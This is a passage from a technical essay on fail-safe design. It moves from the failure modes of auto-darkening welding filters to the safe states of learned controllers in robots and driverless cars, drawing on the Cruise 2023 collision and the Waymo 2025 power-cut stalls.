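The speed figures all assume that the filter detects the arc. 3M's instructions for the Speedglas 9100 warn that it may not darken if something blocks the sensors or if the arc is "totally shielded". This can happen when a welder reaches around a pipe and the pipe or an arm hides the arc from the helmet. The welder may then move and see the arc before any sensor has responded.

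The 9100 has three sensors that react independently, while 3M's SL and 100 series have two. Extra sensors help most when their failures are unrelated. If each sensor had a one in ten chance of being blocked, and blockages were independent, two sensors would both be blocked once in 100 welds and three once in 1,000. But a pipe that hides the arc from one sensor will often hide it from the others, so the benefit of a third sensor is smaller than this. Sensors of different types, as Palmer suggests, could help more, because a pipe that blocks light might not block a magnetic field.

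Weak arcs are another cause of missed detections. TIG welding can use currents of only a few amperes, which produce much less light than ordinary welding. 3M rates its filters separately for TIG welding below and above 20 amperes, and also for work with a "risk for hidden arc".

The European test of switching time doesn't show whether a filter can detect such an arc. Its light source is a xenon lamp that puts about 5,000 lux on the filter. CEN also has a formula for filters that choose their own dark shade according to the brightness of the arc:

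N = 2.93 + 2.25 log₁₀(E)

where N is the shade and E is the light falling on the filter, in lux. At 5,000 lux the formula gives a shade of about 11, so the test lamp represents a fairly bright arc. Shade 8 corresponds to 180 lux, which is 28 times dimmer. A filter could pass the speed test easily and still fail to respond to an arc that calls for shade 8. ISO's 2021 standard does have a requirement for how sensitively a filter detects arcs, but it is optional.

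#### The sensitivity setting

Many filters let the welder adjust how much light triggers them. High sensitivity helps detect weak or partly hidden arcs but makes other lights more likely to darken the window. Low sensitivity prevents these false alarms but makes a missed arc more likely. No setting removes both errors, because some arcs produce a weaker sensor signal than some lamps do.

University of Houston-Clear Lake's safety sheet *Eye and face protection* lists four reasons a filter may stay light when an arc starts: the wrong sensitivity setting, blocked sensors, flat batteries and very cold weather.

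Flashing lights are a common source of false alarms. 3M warns that safety strobes can trigger the 9100 when nobody is welding, even from far away or by reflection, and tells users to shield the welding area from them. Ignoring steady light doesn't prevent this, because a strobe's light fluctuates strongly. The safety lights on a passing vehicle might therefore darken a welder's window when the welder needs to see the vehicle.

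False alarms can also lead to missed arcs. A welder whose window keeps going dark for no reason is likely to turn the sensitivity down, and may forget to turn it back up before a low-current job. One person in the trade told Occupational Health & Safety in 2005 that the early filters had been "racked with problems" but these were mostly solved. Detection has certainly improved, but the warnings about strobes and hidden arcs come from the instructions for a much later generation of filters.

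#### What happens to the eye if the filter misses an arc

In the thesis *Determination of Thermal and Blue Light Photochemical Hazard Protection*, Leonel (2009) examined how much visible light an automatic welding filter must block if it fails to switch. Leonel applied exposure limits that were then new, and less strict than the earlier ones, to both real and hypothetical light spectra. Leonel concluded that filters with a darkest state of shade 11 or higher need to block some visible light even in the light state, and found that an existing filter protected the eye by a wide margin when it didn't darken.

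This is more reassuring than the estimate of 7 to 36 seconds. The choice of exposure limits and the amount of blue light the particular filter blocked may each explain part of the difference. Even 7 seconds gives a welder time to look away, so a single missed arc is unlikely to injure the retina, though repeated failures could.

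## What happens when the filter's power or electronics fail?

An auto-darkening filter that loses power usually settles at a shade between its light and dark states. Manufacturers call this fail-safe, and the European standard did not require the lens to go fully dark, though many people take the term to mean that it does.

Under the power-off clause in CEN's 2003 standard, an unpowered filter may be up to nine shades lighter than its darkest state. A shade 13 filter could therefore drop to shade 4 without power, where it passes about 5% of visible light, roughly 7,200 times as much as at shade 13. The light state of such a filter is often shade 3, so the unpowered filter may be only one shade darker than its light state.

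The clause is even less strict for filters that don't go as dark. A filter that switches between shades 3 and 12 complies if it stays in its light state, because 12 minus 9 is 3. One that goes no darker than shade 10 could in principle comply at shade 1, which blocks no visible light.

Shade 4 is only a little safer than shade 3. Exposure would reach the blue-light limit in an estimated 19 to 97 seconds through a shade 4 window, compared with the earlier estimate of 7 to 36 seconds for shade 3. The fixed layer still blocks ultraviolet and infrared without power.

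ISO's 2021 standard has no clause headed "power off". Its clauses on automatic filters cover transmittance, switching and holding times, manual shade control, heat and arc detection, so any limit on the shade of an unpowered filter would have to be among the transmittance requirements. European standards bodies had until September 2024 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

The industry association's list of main changes in the 2025 edition of Z87.1, the US standard, does not mention unpowered filters. Baker, writing about the 2003 edition, links constant ultraviolet and infrared protection to the standard but describes the unpowered shade only as typical. A buyer should therefore check the power-off state of the particular model.

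### Why a fast cell fails clear

A liquid crystal cell can be designed to darken either when the electronics apply a voltage or when they remove it. Palmer's thesis explains why designers want a cell that darkens as fast as the first type but, like the second, is dark without power.

The fast cells sit between crossed polarisers and darken when a voltage untwists their molecules. If the voltage disappears, the molecules twist back and the window clears, even if the arc is still burning.

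Rotating one polariser by 90 degrees reverses this behaviour. Both polarisers now pass light that vibrates in the same direction. With no voltage, the twisted molecules rotate the vibration by 90 degrees, so the second polariser absorbs the light and the window is dark. A voltage removes the twist and makes the window clear, so a dead battery leaves it dark.

This arrangement is slow in normal use. When an arc starts, the electronics can only remove the voltage and wait for the molecules to relax, which takes about ten times as long as forcing them with a voltage. Palmer found that the relaxation time rises in proportion to the cell's thickness, so a thinner cell relaxes sooner.

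Suppose a cell takes 3 milliseconds to darken if a voltage drives it and 30 milliseconds if it darkens by relaxing. The European limit for darkening from shade 3 is 5 milliseconds for a shade 12 filter, 15 for shade 11 and 40 for shade 10. Driving the cell is therefore fast enough for shade 12, but relaxation is too slow for anything darker than shade 10.

Cells that are dark at rest also keep a more even shade across viewing angles. A designer who chooses the faster cell therefore gives up some evenness across the window as well as the dark power-off state.

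### Adding a cell with dye in it

Most filters on sale in 1995 combined twisted cells for speed with a "guest-host" cell, which is dark at rest, for safety.

A guest-host cell contains a dye (the guest) dissolved in liquid crystal (the host). The long dye molecules align with the liquid crystal molecules and absorb light that vibrates along their length. With no voltage, they lie across the path of the light and absorb much of it. A voltage turns both kinds of molecule to point along the path, so the dye stops absorbing and the cell becomes clear. If the voltage is lost, the cell darkens again.

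Because the dye absorbs the light, the cell doesn't need polarisers. It adds its shades to those of the twisted cells, and it can darken more slowly because they have already cut the light.

Palmer notes that the extra cell makes the filter more expensive to produce and adds weight to a helmet that a welder has to wear all day. The cell also needs a voltage whenever the filter is waiting for an arc, so it draws some current even when nobody is welding.

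### A cell that is dark, then clear, then dark again

Palmer looked for a single cell that could do both jobs, and found one that is dark at 0 volts, clear at about 2.4 volts and dark again at higher voltages.

How a twisted cell changes the polarisation of light depends on the wavelength and the cell's thickness. Palmer used an 8-micrometre cell, which is thicker than usual, and set the crossed polarisers at 45 degrees to the rubbing directions on the glass. At rest, this cell blocks most green light and passes red and blue, so it looks pinkish red. The interference filter in front of it passes mainly green, so little light gets through both, and the window rests at about shade 5.7.

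At about 2.4 volts the molecules tilt partway, which removes the colour, lets green light through and clears the window to about shade 3.5. At higher voltages the molecules tilt almost completely and stop changing the light's polarisation, so the crossed polarisers block light of every colour. At 10 volts the window reaches shade 10.7.

If the filter loses voltage while waiting for an arc, the window darkens by 2.2 shades and passes about a ninth as much light as before. Palmer calls this difference in shade the safe-state shade step.

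The cell darkens as fast as an ordinary fast cell because the electronics drive it from clear to dark with a voltage. It was slightly faster at low voltages, since its molecules are already partly tilted in the clear state, but the difference almost disappeared above 12 volts.

#### The view at an angle

The polariser setting that gives the largest safety step also gives a poor view at an angle. The window darkens away from the centre when clear, which narrows the welder's field of view, and lets in too much light at steep angles when partly dark, particularly beyond about 20 degrees.

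Palmer tried several remedies. Adding a stretched plastic film on each side of the cell made the view somewhat more even, but it made the dark state more than a shade lighter, and the view at an angle was still inadequate. A cell with no twist gave a better view and rested at shade 5.3, but at 10 volts it was only 3.1 shades darker than in its clearest state, far too little for a filter that has to go from shade 3 to shade 13.

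The best compromise used two thinner cells with a twist of 70 degrees instead of 90, and polarisers turned away from the setting that gives the largest step. This gave a wide, even view and a dark state of shade 13.3 at 10 volts. But the safety step fell to 1.2 shades, so an unpowered window would still pass almost a third as much light as it does in its light state. Palmer concluded that the new kind of cell worked but performed worse optically than a clear-at-rest design in the same thesis.

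The voltages also imply a problem with a fading battery. If the voltage on Palmer's cell fell from 10 volts to zero during a weld, the window would go clear at 2.4 volts before going dark again, so the safety step would help only once the voltage was almost gone.

### What an intermediate shade is good for

Speedglas' *Introduction to Auto-Darkening Welding Filters (ADF's)* (2005) describes the power-off state under the heading "Fail-Safe Darkening". An unpowered filter is at an intermediate dark shade, and the welder has to switch it on to make it clear. The filter returns to the same intermediate shade after a catastrophic failure. Baker, who worked for 3M, writes that an unpowered filter is almost always at an intermediate shade, typically shade 6.

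Shade 6 passes 0.72% of visible light, about a seventh of what shade 4 passes, so such a filter does considerably better than CEN's clause required of a shade 13 filter. By the same estimate as before, exposure to an arc through it would reach the blue-light limit in about 2 to 12 minutes. The European recommendations in Palmer give shade 6 for gas welding with 200 to 800 litres of acetylene an hour, where the flame is much dimmer than an arc.

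Losing power can make the window darker or lighter, depending on when it happens. A filter that fails while waiting for an arc darkens from shade 3 to shade 6. If a filter at shade 13 fails in the middle of a weld, it lightens to shade 6, and the welder suddenly gets 1,000 times as much light. That is still about 19 times less than shade 3 would let through, so the intermediate shade limits the exposure while the welder looks away or stops the arc.

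The intermediate shade may be more useful as a warning before the weld. A shade 6 window is so dim in ordinary workshop light that a welder will probably notice a flat battery before striking an arc. A filter that rests at shade 3 looks the same whether its battery is flat or full, so the welder finds out only when the arc lights. CEN's clause allowed a filter with a darkest state of shade 12 to rest at shade 3.

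### When the filter has power but misses the arc

A dark power-off state doesn't protect a welder whose filter has power but fails to detect the arc. A filter with a guest-host cell applies a voltage to keep the cell clear until it detects an arc. If spatter covers the sensors, the voltage stays on and the window stays clear after the arc starts. Palmer's cell would also stay clear, because the electronics would hold it at 2.4 volts.

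The filter enters its power-off state only when it loses voltage, and failing to detect an arc doesn't cut the voltage. A covered sensor can also give the same signal as an uncovered one when nobody nearby is welding.

The label "fail-safe" therefore applies to a loss of voltage but not to a missed arc. To avoid missed arcs, welders have to rely on maintenance and choosing the right filter. Baker advises them to wash the outer protective plate often with soap and water, replace it when necessary, and buy a filter rated for their process and current.

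### Faults in the electronics

Electronics can also fail partially. Klein (2003) examined such faults at INRS, the French occupational safety institute, in *Filtres électro-optiques de soudage à l'arc*. European law required protective equipment to provide a guaranteed level of protection, but the 1994 edition of the standard for automatic filters only partly accounted for the filters' electronics. Klein wanted to fill that gap with a method from machine safety.

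The European standard EN 954-1 sorted the safety circuits of machines into categories, and Klein assigned the electronics of a welding filter to category B. A circuit in this category has to do its job and withstand the conditions expected in use, but a fault may reduce the protection. Safety therefore depends mainly on components that seldom fail. Breathing equipment with electronic circuits, by contrast, had to maintain protection when a component failed.

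Category B seems a reasonable choice for a welding filter because the fixed layer keeps working when the electronics fail, and most people turn away from an arc that dazzles them. Someone using a faulty breathing device in toxic air may have neither advantage. The choice would be much harder to defend if the switching layer also had to provide the ultraviolet protection.

#### Interference and weak batteries

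Klein exposed filters bought on the market to electromagnetic interference as strong as that in an ordinary industrial environment. Some went dark without an arc. Klein didn't regard this as a loss of protection, but these filters failed the category B requirement to work properly in their expected surroundings.

The article doesn't give the number of filters Klein tested or the number that darkened. The experiment shows that this fault exists but not how common it is, and Klein warns against applying the result to all filters. The unwanted darkening was safe for the welder's eyes, but it could obscure their view while they were handling hot metal or moving around. Interference might not always darken a filter, because Klein describes its general effect on a circuit as corrupting information.

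The power supply can cause more dangerous faults. Klein describes two common arrangements. In one, light-sensitive cells power the filter from sunlight or the arc, sometimes with a small rechargeable battery as a buffer. In the other, a long-life battery supplies most of the power and a light-sensitive cell extends the battery's life. If the supply is incorrect, the filter may switch to the wrong shade, darken only partially or not switch at all.

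A low voltage also slows darkening. By Palmer's formula, a cell takes about twice as long to darken when its voltage is 30% below normal. A filter that only just met its time limit with a full battery would then exceed it, but one with a comfortable margin would still meet it.

The fault may also affect just one of the liquid crystal cells. Many filters have two in a row, and their contributions add up on the shade scale. Suppose each cell contributes half of the nine shades between shade 3 and shade 12. If a broken contact leaves one cell clear, the window reaches only shade 7.5 and passes about 85 times as much light as it should. The welder would still see the window darken, and the only sign of the fault might be that the arc looked too bright.

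#### The tests Klein proposed

The existing standard already tested filters for heat, cold, impact, ultraviolet and fire. Klein proposed adding tests for other conditions that a helmet meets in use:

| Condition | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Drops | Three falls from 1 metre onto concrete, with the front of the helmet facing down |
| Static electricity | Discharges of 15,000 volts through the air to the inside of the filter |
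| Radio waves | 10 volts per metre from 27 MHz to 1 GHz, and 30 volts per metre from 800 to 960 MHz and from 1.4 to 2 GHz |
| Faulty or draining battery | Slow changes in supply voltage, from 15% above normal to 30% below |
| Dust and water | A dust-tight housing that also keeps out splashes (a rating of IP 64) |

Klein also suggested lowering the cold test from −5 °C to perhaps −15 °C, because welders may work outdoors in winter. There was no vibration test, because Klein thought a welding helmet would not face such conditions in use.

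The laboratory would measure the filter's performance after the drop and static tests, but during the radio and battery tests, to catch temporary faults. Radio waves can also upset the measuring instruments, so Klein used optical fibres to carry the light to detectors outside the test area. An arc lamp with a shutter imitated the start of a weld, and a second lamp provided the visible light for measuring how dark the filter became.

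CEN's new edition, published in the same year as Klein's article, has a power-off test, but its list of test methods includes none for static, radio waves or a weak battery. A filter could therefore pass the power-off test with no battery and still malfunction with a half-flat one. ISO's standard includes a drop test for welding protectors and a heat test for automatic filters, but it has no heading for electromagnetic interference or supply voltage, and its normal temperature range still starts at −5 °C.

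### What still protects the eye?

The table lists the main failures for a filter with a light state of shade 3 and a power-off state of shade 6.

| Failure | What the window does when an arc starts | What still protects the eye |
|---|---|---|
| Dead battery | Stays at shade 6 | The fixed layer and the power-off shade |
| Weak battery | May darken too little, too slowly or not at all | The fixed layer and any darkening that still occurs |
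| Blocked sensors | Stays at shade 3 | The fixed layer |
| Circuit stuck in the light state | Stays at shade 3 | The fixed layer |
| Slow switching in the cold | Darkens fully, but after a longer flash | The fixed layer throughout, and the dark state after the flash |
| Missing fixed layer | Darkens normally | The glass, which absorbs much of the ultraviolet but little near infrared |

The power-off shade helps only when the battery is dead. A stuck circuit and a blocked sensor affect the eye in the same way, because the electronics keep the window clear in both cases. The fixed layer helps in every row of the table except the last.

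A filter can also fail in only part of the window. *Total Tools (Importing) Pty Ltd—Hornet Fixed Shade Welding Helmet*, a recall notice from Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, describes a lens whose top corners "do not darken when constant light is applied". It warns of possible eye damage and tells buyers to stop using the helmet and return it for a refund.

The product's name makes this case hard to interpret, because a fixed-shade lens is always dark and doesn't switch. "Fixed shade" might mean an automatic filter with a single dark shade that the welder can't adjust. In that case the battery and sensors could be working properly while arc light came through the corners. But the notice gives no cause, measurements or reports of injury, and its description of the fault may be inaccurate.

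## What is the safe state of a learned controller?

A welding filter's default is easy to choose because a dark window is nearly always safe for the eye. The filter can also darken almost instantly, and a false alarm usually blocks the welder's view for only a moment.

Designers who want to copy the welding filter's fail-safe default in a learned controller need a state that is just as safe, takes no longer to reach, and causes as little trouble when entered by mistake. For most machines, the obvious candidate is to stop moving.

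### When is stopping enough?

A robot arm behind a fence has almost as clear a safe default as the filter, which is to stop. If its tip moves at 1 metre per second and the brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it stops in 0.2 seconds, after 10 centimetres. A needless stop delays work by a few seconds. The brakes have to clamp when they lose power, or the arm would sag under its own weight. Stopping is the wrong default only in unusual cases, for example when the arm has pinned somebody against a table and has to back away to free them.

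A safe state is harder to reach for a car in traffic. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), braking firmly at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 4.3 seconds and 64 metres to stop. It then stands in a fast lane, where the next driver may run into it. To stop somewhere safer, it must keep sensing, steering and braking until it reaches the hard shoulder. It must therefore be fail-operational for perhaps half a minute, after which it can stay parked without working electronics.

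An airliner needs far longer to reach a safe state. A descent from 11,000 metres at 10 metres per second takes 18 minutes and has to end at a runway, so the flight controls must be fail-operational throughout.

| System and default | Is the default safe? | Time to reach it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding filter goes dark | Nearly always | Milliseconds or less | A moment's view |
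| Fenced robot arm stops | Usually | A fraction of a second | Seconds of production |
| Car in traffic stops | Depends on where it stops | Seconds, or longer to reach a shoulder | A delay, a blocked road or a crash |
| Airliner lands | Yes, on a runway | Many minutes | A diverted flight |

Designers can also vary the default according to what still works. Cruise (2024), a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, described five "degraded states" in a filing with California's public utilities regulator. In the mildest, the car finishes its day's work and is then repaired. In the second, it completes the current trip under tighter limits, and in the third, it pulls over. In the fourth, a secondary driving system steers the car clear of places such as intersections as it slows down. In the fifth, the main driving system has failed completely and the car brakes quickly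 and stops in its lane, so a car that has lost more capability is likely to stop in a worse place.

### What is a "minimal risk condition"?

Standards for automated driving call the state at the end of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. The British standards body BSI defines it in *Minimal risk condition* (2023) as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. BSI adds that the form of this condition depends on where the vehicle is and what has gone wrong. A car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop immediately.

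The name implies a lower risk than the definition requires. BSI's first version, from January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but by June of that year the definition required only a stop intended to reduce the risk. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the American definition also doesn't require the risk to be minimal in any objective sense.

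That American definition comes from J3016, which sets out the levels of driving automation. At level 3, a human has to take over when the system can't continue. At level 4, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. An essay from the technology law centre Stanford CIS (2022) argues that the definition becomes circular if a minimal risk condition is just the best state that a given system can reach. A car designed with no way to reach the shoulder would then satisfy the definition whenever it stopped in a live lane.

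The essay distinguishes the state a system can reach from the state people should expect it to reach. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the attainable state and the expected one. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors but leaves the car drivable, the system may still have to stop in the lane. But people should expect a drivable car to reach the shoulder, so the system has failed. The distinction is useful because it stops designers from lowering the standard by building a less capable car.

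The vocabulary is still changing. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) classifies the ways a driverless vehicle can be stationary. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. A draft amendment from May 2026, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is more accurate than "minimal" because a stop may remove one risk and create another.

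### Failures that give no signal

A default also needs a trigger. Some failures provide one, such as a dead power supply, a crashed program, or a missing message that was due every tenth of a second. Engineers can detect all of these without knowing anything about driving. For example, they can fit a timer that restarts whenever the controller sends a command and applies the brakes if it runs out.

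A learned controller can also fail while everything keeps running. It receives an input unlike anything in its training data, computes a wrong action, and sends it on time and in the right format. The timer restarts and the default never takes effect, just as a welding filter with covered sensors never enters its power-off state.

The controller's own confidence is a poor warning. Many neural networks that classify images give each class a score s and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

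pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose a network can only classify objects as a car, pedestrian or cyclist, and the camera picks up a mattress that has fallen off a lorry. If the scores for those classes are 6, 1 and 0, in that order, the network assigns "car" a probability of 99.1%. The three probabilities have to add up to 100%, so they only compare the known classes with one another and leave nothing for "none of these".

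Designers can add a separate detector that measures how far an input lies from the training data, but such detectors are hard to use when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of those and raises an alarm for 1% of familiar inputs. In a million inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar inputs, the same trade-off as with a welding filter's sensitivity setting.

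Researchers still treat the safe state of a learned controller as an open problem. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's high benchmark score doesn't establish that the whole system will fail safely in unforeseen conditions. They want each learned component to report "unknown" or a degraded status when its uncertainty is too high or its assumptions no longer hold. A failure that would otherwise be silent could then trigger a default. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test how reliably a component can recognise when to report these statuses.

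Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested a related problem in a driving simulator. They made a planner issue commands that were safe at the time but wrong for the trip, such as skipping a required checkpoint or driving into a restricted zone. They then ran several monitors 108 times each:

| Monitor | Fault detection rate | Successful trips |
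|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Checks only driving safety, such as the distance to other cars (three versions) | 0% | 40% to 48% |
| Checks the trip's rules against the present state | 41% | 44% |
| Predicts ahead and checks both driving safety and the trip's rules | 59% | 73% |

The zeros for the safety-only monitors are unsurprising, because those monitors had no information about the route. The monitor in the third row detected many of the faults but didn't improve the success rate, because it often intervened too late to save the trip. The best monitor, which had explicit rules for what counts as a good trip, had a detection rate of only 59%.

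Tsai and Hariri inserted the faults deliberately, mostly into the commands of a rule-based planner, so their figures don't measure how well a system detects unfamiliar inputs. Detecting those is probably harder, because nobody can write rules for all of them in advance.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise's taxis had a default response to collisions, which made a collision in San Francisco much worse on 2 October 2023. At about 9:29 p.m., a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise taxi.

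The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. According to the reports the company filed with the regulator, the taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and a front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

The software then had to choose between keeping the car stopped and pulling it out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that this choice depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was on the car and how severe it seemed. Just before the impact, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, had a clear view only of the pedestrian's raised leg. The software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it and classified the collision as a side impact.

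A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the taxi was programmed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already there, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software rejected the position and looked for another.

The taxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then started moving again with the pedestrian underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

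A much simpler check ended the manoeuvre. Her body resisted the car's motion, so one rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others. The accumulated difference put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact, and it stopped three seconds later. Koopman notes from the investigation that without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The taxi was not in a degraded state before the collision either, so a default triggered by loss of signal would not have activated. Cruise redacted much of the public description of its collision detection, so it is unclear how much of it was trained on data. But learned controllers are difficult because they can fail the way this system did, by reaching a wrong conclusion while running normally and acting on it at once.

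Koopman argues that a car that hits an unidentified object should not move until a person has checked the situation. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that earlier public criticism of robotaxis for blocking San Francisco's streets may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of traffic quickly. This is conjecture, though it fits the design.

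In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over five million miles by then, so the expected number of such collisions was about 0.05 to 0.5. One had happened, so either Cruise was unlucky or its estimate was too low. The recall covered 950 cars, and Cruise reported that with the new software the taxi would have stayed where it was. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, also investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians before any collision.

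### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo, another robotaxi company, had a rule much like Koopman's for some situations at traffic lights. If a car's software was uncertain, the car waited for a person. The rule worked until many cars needed a person at the same time.

On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But many requests for confirmation came at once and created a backlog.

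Waymo (2026) gave the details in a later filing with the state regulator. Requests rose sharply at about 5 pm, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

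Those 1,593 stops include waits in ordinary congestion, so the dark signals account for only some of them. The figure also counts stops, not cars, though SFCTA, the county's transport authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area.

Some of the stops did harm. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) report that a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters had to move another before more crews could get into the electricity substation where the power cut had begun. A third blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

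Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars, but the city's records list at least four. SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It also believes that its records undercount the problem because staff were too busy to write everything down.

Waiting for confirmation is a sensible default for one car at one broken traffic light. During the power cut, hundreds of cars waited at once for the same remote staff, so each request made the others wait longer. Stanford CIS observed from pictures of the day that stopped robotaxis even blocked one another. Welding filters don't have this problem, because one welder's dark filter doesn't block another welder's view.

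Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there request confirmation less often. This will keep traffic moving, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions. An internal alert now warns staff of a sudden rise in confirmation requests.

### Is a stop worth its cost?

Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still, and Waymo's cars stayed still when many of them should have moved. Designers can weigh these two errors with an expected-cost comparison. Let p be the probability that there is real danger, H the harm that a stop would then avoid, and C the cost of a stop that turns out to be needless. Stopping is the better default if

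p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (H + C). The right-hand side of the second form is the break-even probability, above which it pays to stop.

Suppose a car's detector raises an alarm about an unfamiliar input. As in the earlier example, about one alarm in 100 is real, so p is 1%. Assume that every real alarm means danger, that driving on into danger would do $1 million of harm, and that stopping would prevent it. On a quiet street, a needless stop wastes $10 of people's time. The expected benefit of stopping is then about $10,000 and the expected cost about $10, so the car should stop, even though 99 out of 100 such stops will be needless.

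Stopping on a motorway is itself dangerous. If the stop has a 2% chance of causing another crash that also does $1 million of harm, C rises to $20,010, and H falls to $979,990 because the harm from the stop is subtracted from the harm it avoids. The expected benefit of stopping is now about $9,800 and the expected cost about $19,810, so driving on is better.

The table also includes a stop during a power cut, which has a 1 in 200 chance of delaying an emergency vehicle and causing $1 million of harm. All the figures are invented for illustration.

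| Where the car would stop | C | p × H | (1 − p) × C | Better choice | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | $10 | $10,000 | $10 | Stop | 0.001% |
| City street in a power cut | $5,010 | $9,950 | $4,960 | Stop | 0.5% |
| Motorway lane | $20,010 | $9,800 | $19,810 | Drive on | 2% |

The right default for the same alarm from the same detector differs from place to place. In the power cut, the choice also depends heavily on p. A single dark traffic light may be a sign of something odd, but after a hundred of them the next is no surprise. If p is really 0.1%, the car should go. Waymo's new information about power cuts helps by giving the car a reason to treat a dark signal as less suspicious.

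Shutting everything down on an airliner in flight would destroy the aircraft whether or not the alarm was real. The shutdown avoids no harm, so H is zero and no value of p can justify it. Designers therefore have to make such a system fail-operational.

Besides stopping or driving on as before, a car can slow down, leave a larger gap or head for the shoulder, and designers can work out the expected harm of each. On the motorway, slowing down and pulling over will often be better than either option in the table, as long as the car's sensors still work well enough for it to do so.

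The hardest number to obtain is p. If the learned controller supplies it, it will be wrong exactly when the controller is confidently wrong. Cruise's software in effect treated the chance that a person was under the car as negligible, and with p close to zero, the formula would also have favoured pulling over.

Designers can instead set p themselves for certain events. After a collision with anything other than a vehicle, they could have the car act as though someone might be underneath until a person has checked. That would cause many needless stops, but blocking traffic for a few minutes is far less harmful than dragging somebody along the road. Unlike a fixed layer, however, this rule depends on the car detecting that it has hit something.

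## Which harms can fixed physical limits rule out?

A motor has a maximum force that no command can make it exceed. Physical limits like this are the closest counterpart to the filter's interference coating because they hold regardless of the controller's commands or the sensor readings.

The simplest fixed physical limit is a mechanical stop, such as a steel block that a robot arm hits at the end of its permitted travel. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current standard for industrial robots, lists mechanical limits separately from electro-mechanical and software-based ones. A software limit needs a working position sensor and a correct program, whereas a block only has to be strong enough to stop the arm.

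A speed governor limits how fast something moves. In a traditional lift, weights on a spinning wheel swing outwards as the lift speeds up, and trip a brake at a set speed. The governor has to react, so it is strictly speaking a switching layer, but the lift's own motion drives it, without electronics. Many road vehicles instead have an electronic limiter that cuts engine power when a sensor detects too high a speed, so a faulty sensor can defeat it.

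Electric motors can also have built-in limits. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the supply voltage limits its top speed, so a weak power supply limits torque and speed. Suppose a motor produces 0.1 newton metres per ampere, its supply can deliver at most 5 amperes, and gears multiply the torque by 20. At the end of a half-metre arm, the motor can push with up to 20 newtons, about the weight of a 2 kg bag.

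But limiting the motor's force doesn't limit the force of a blow. If those 20 newtons push a 5 kg arm freely for a metre, the arm reaches 2.8 metres per second. At that speed, by the formula in the next part, it would hit a trapped hand with about 1,700 newtons. Designers therefore have to limit speed and moving mass as well.

### How hard may a robot hit someone?

Engineers have worked out such limits in detail for robots that share a workspace with people. Under a method called power and force limiting, a moving robot may touch a person if the force and pressure stay below the limits set for the part of the body it touches.

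Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace many of these limits to a University of Mainz study that measured how much pressure it takes to cause pain at 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults. For contacts shorter than half a second, the limits are twice as high, except on the skull, forehead and face.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the method treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The robot's effective mass m_R is the part of its mass that takes part in the collision, m_H is the effective mass of the body part, and k is the stiffness of the tissue. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the force F is greatest, and the energy stored in the tissue is

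F² / (2k) = ½ × μ × v²

where v is the robot's speed before impact and μ, the reduced mass, is given by 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H. The highest permitted speed is therefore

v_max = F_max / √(k × μ)

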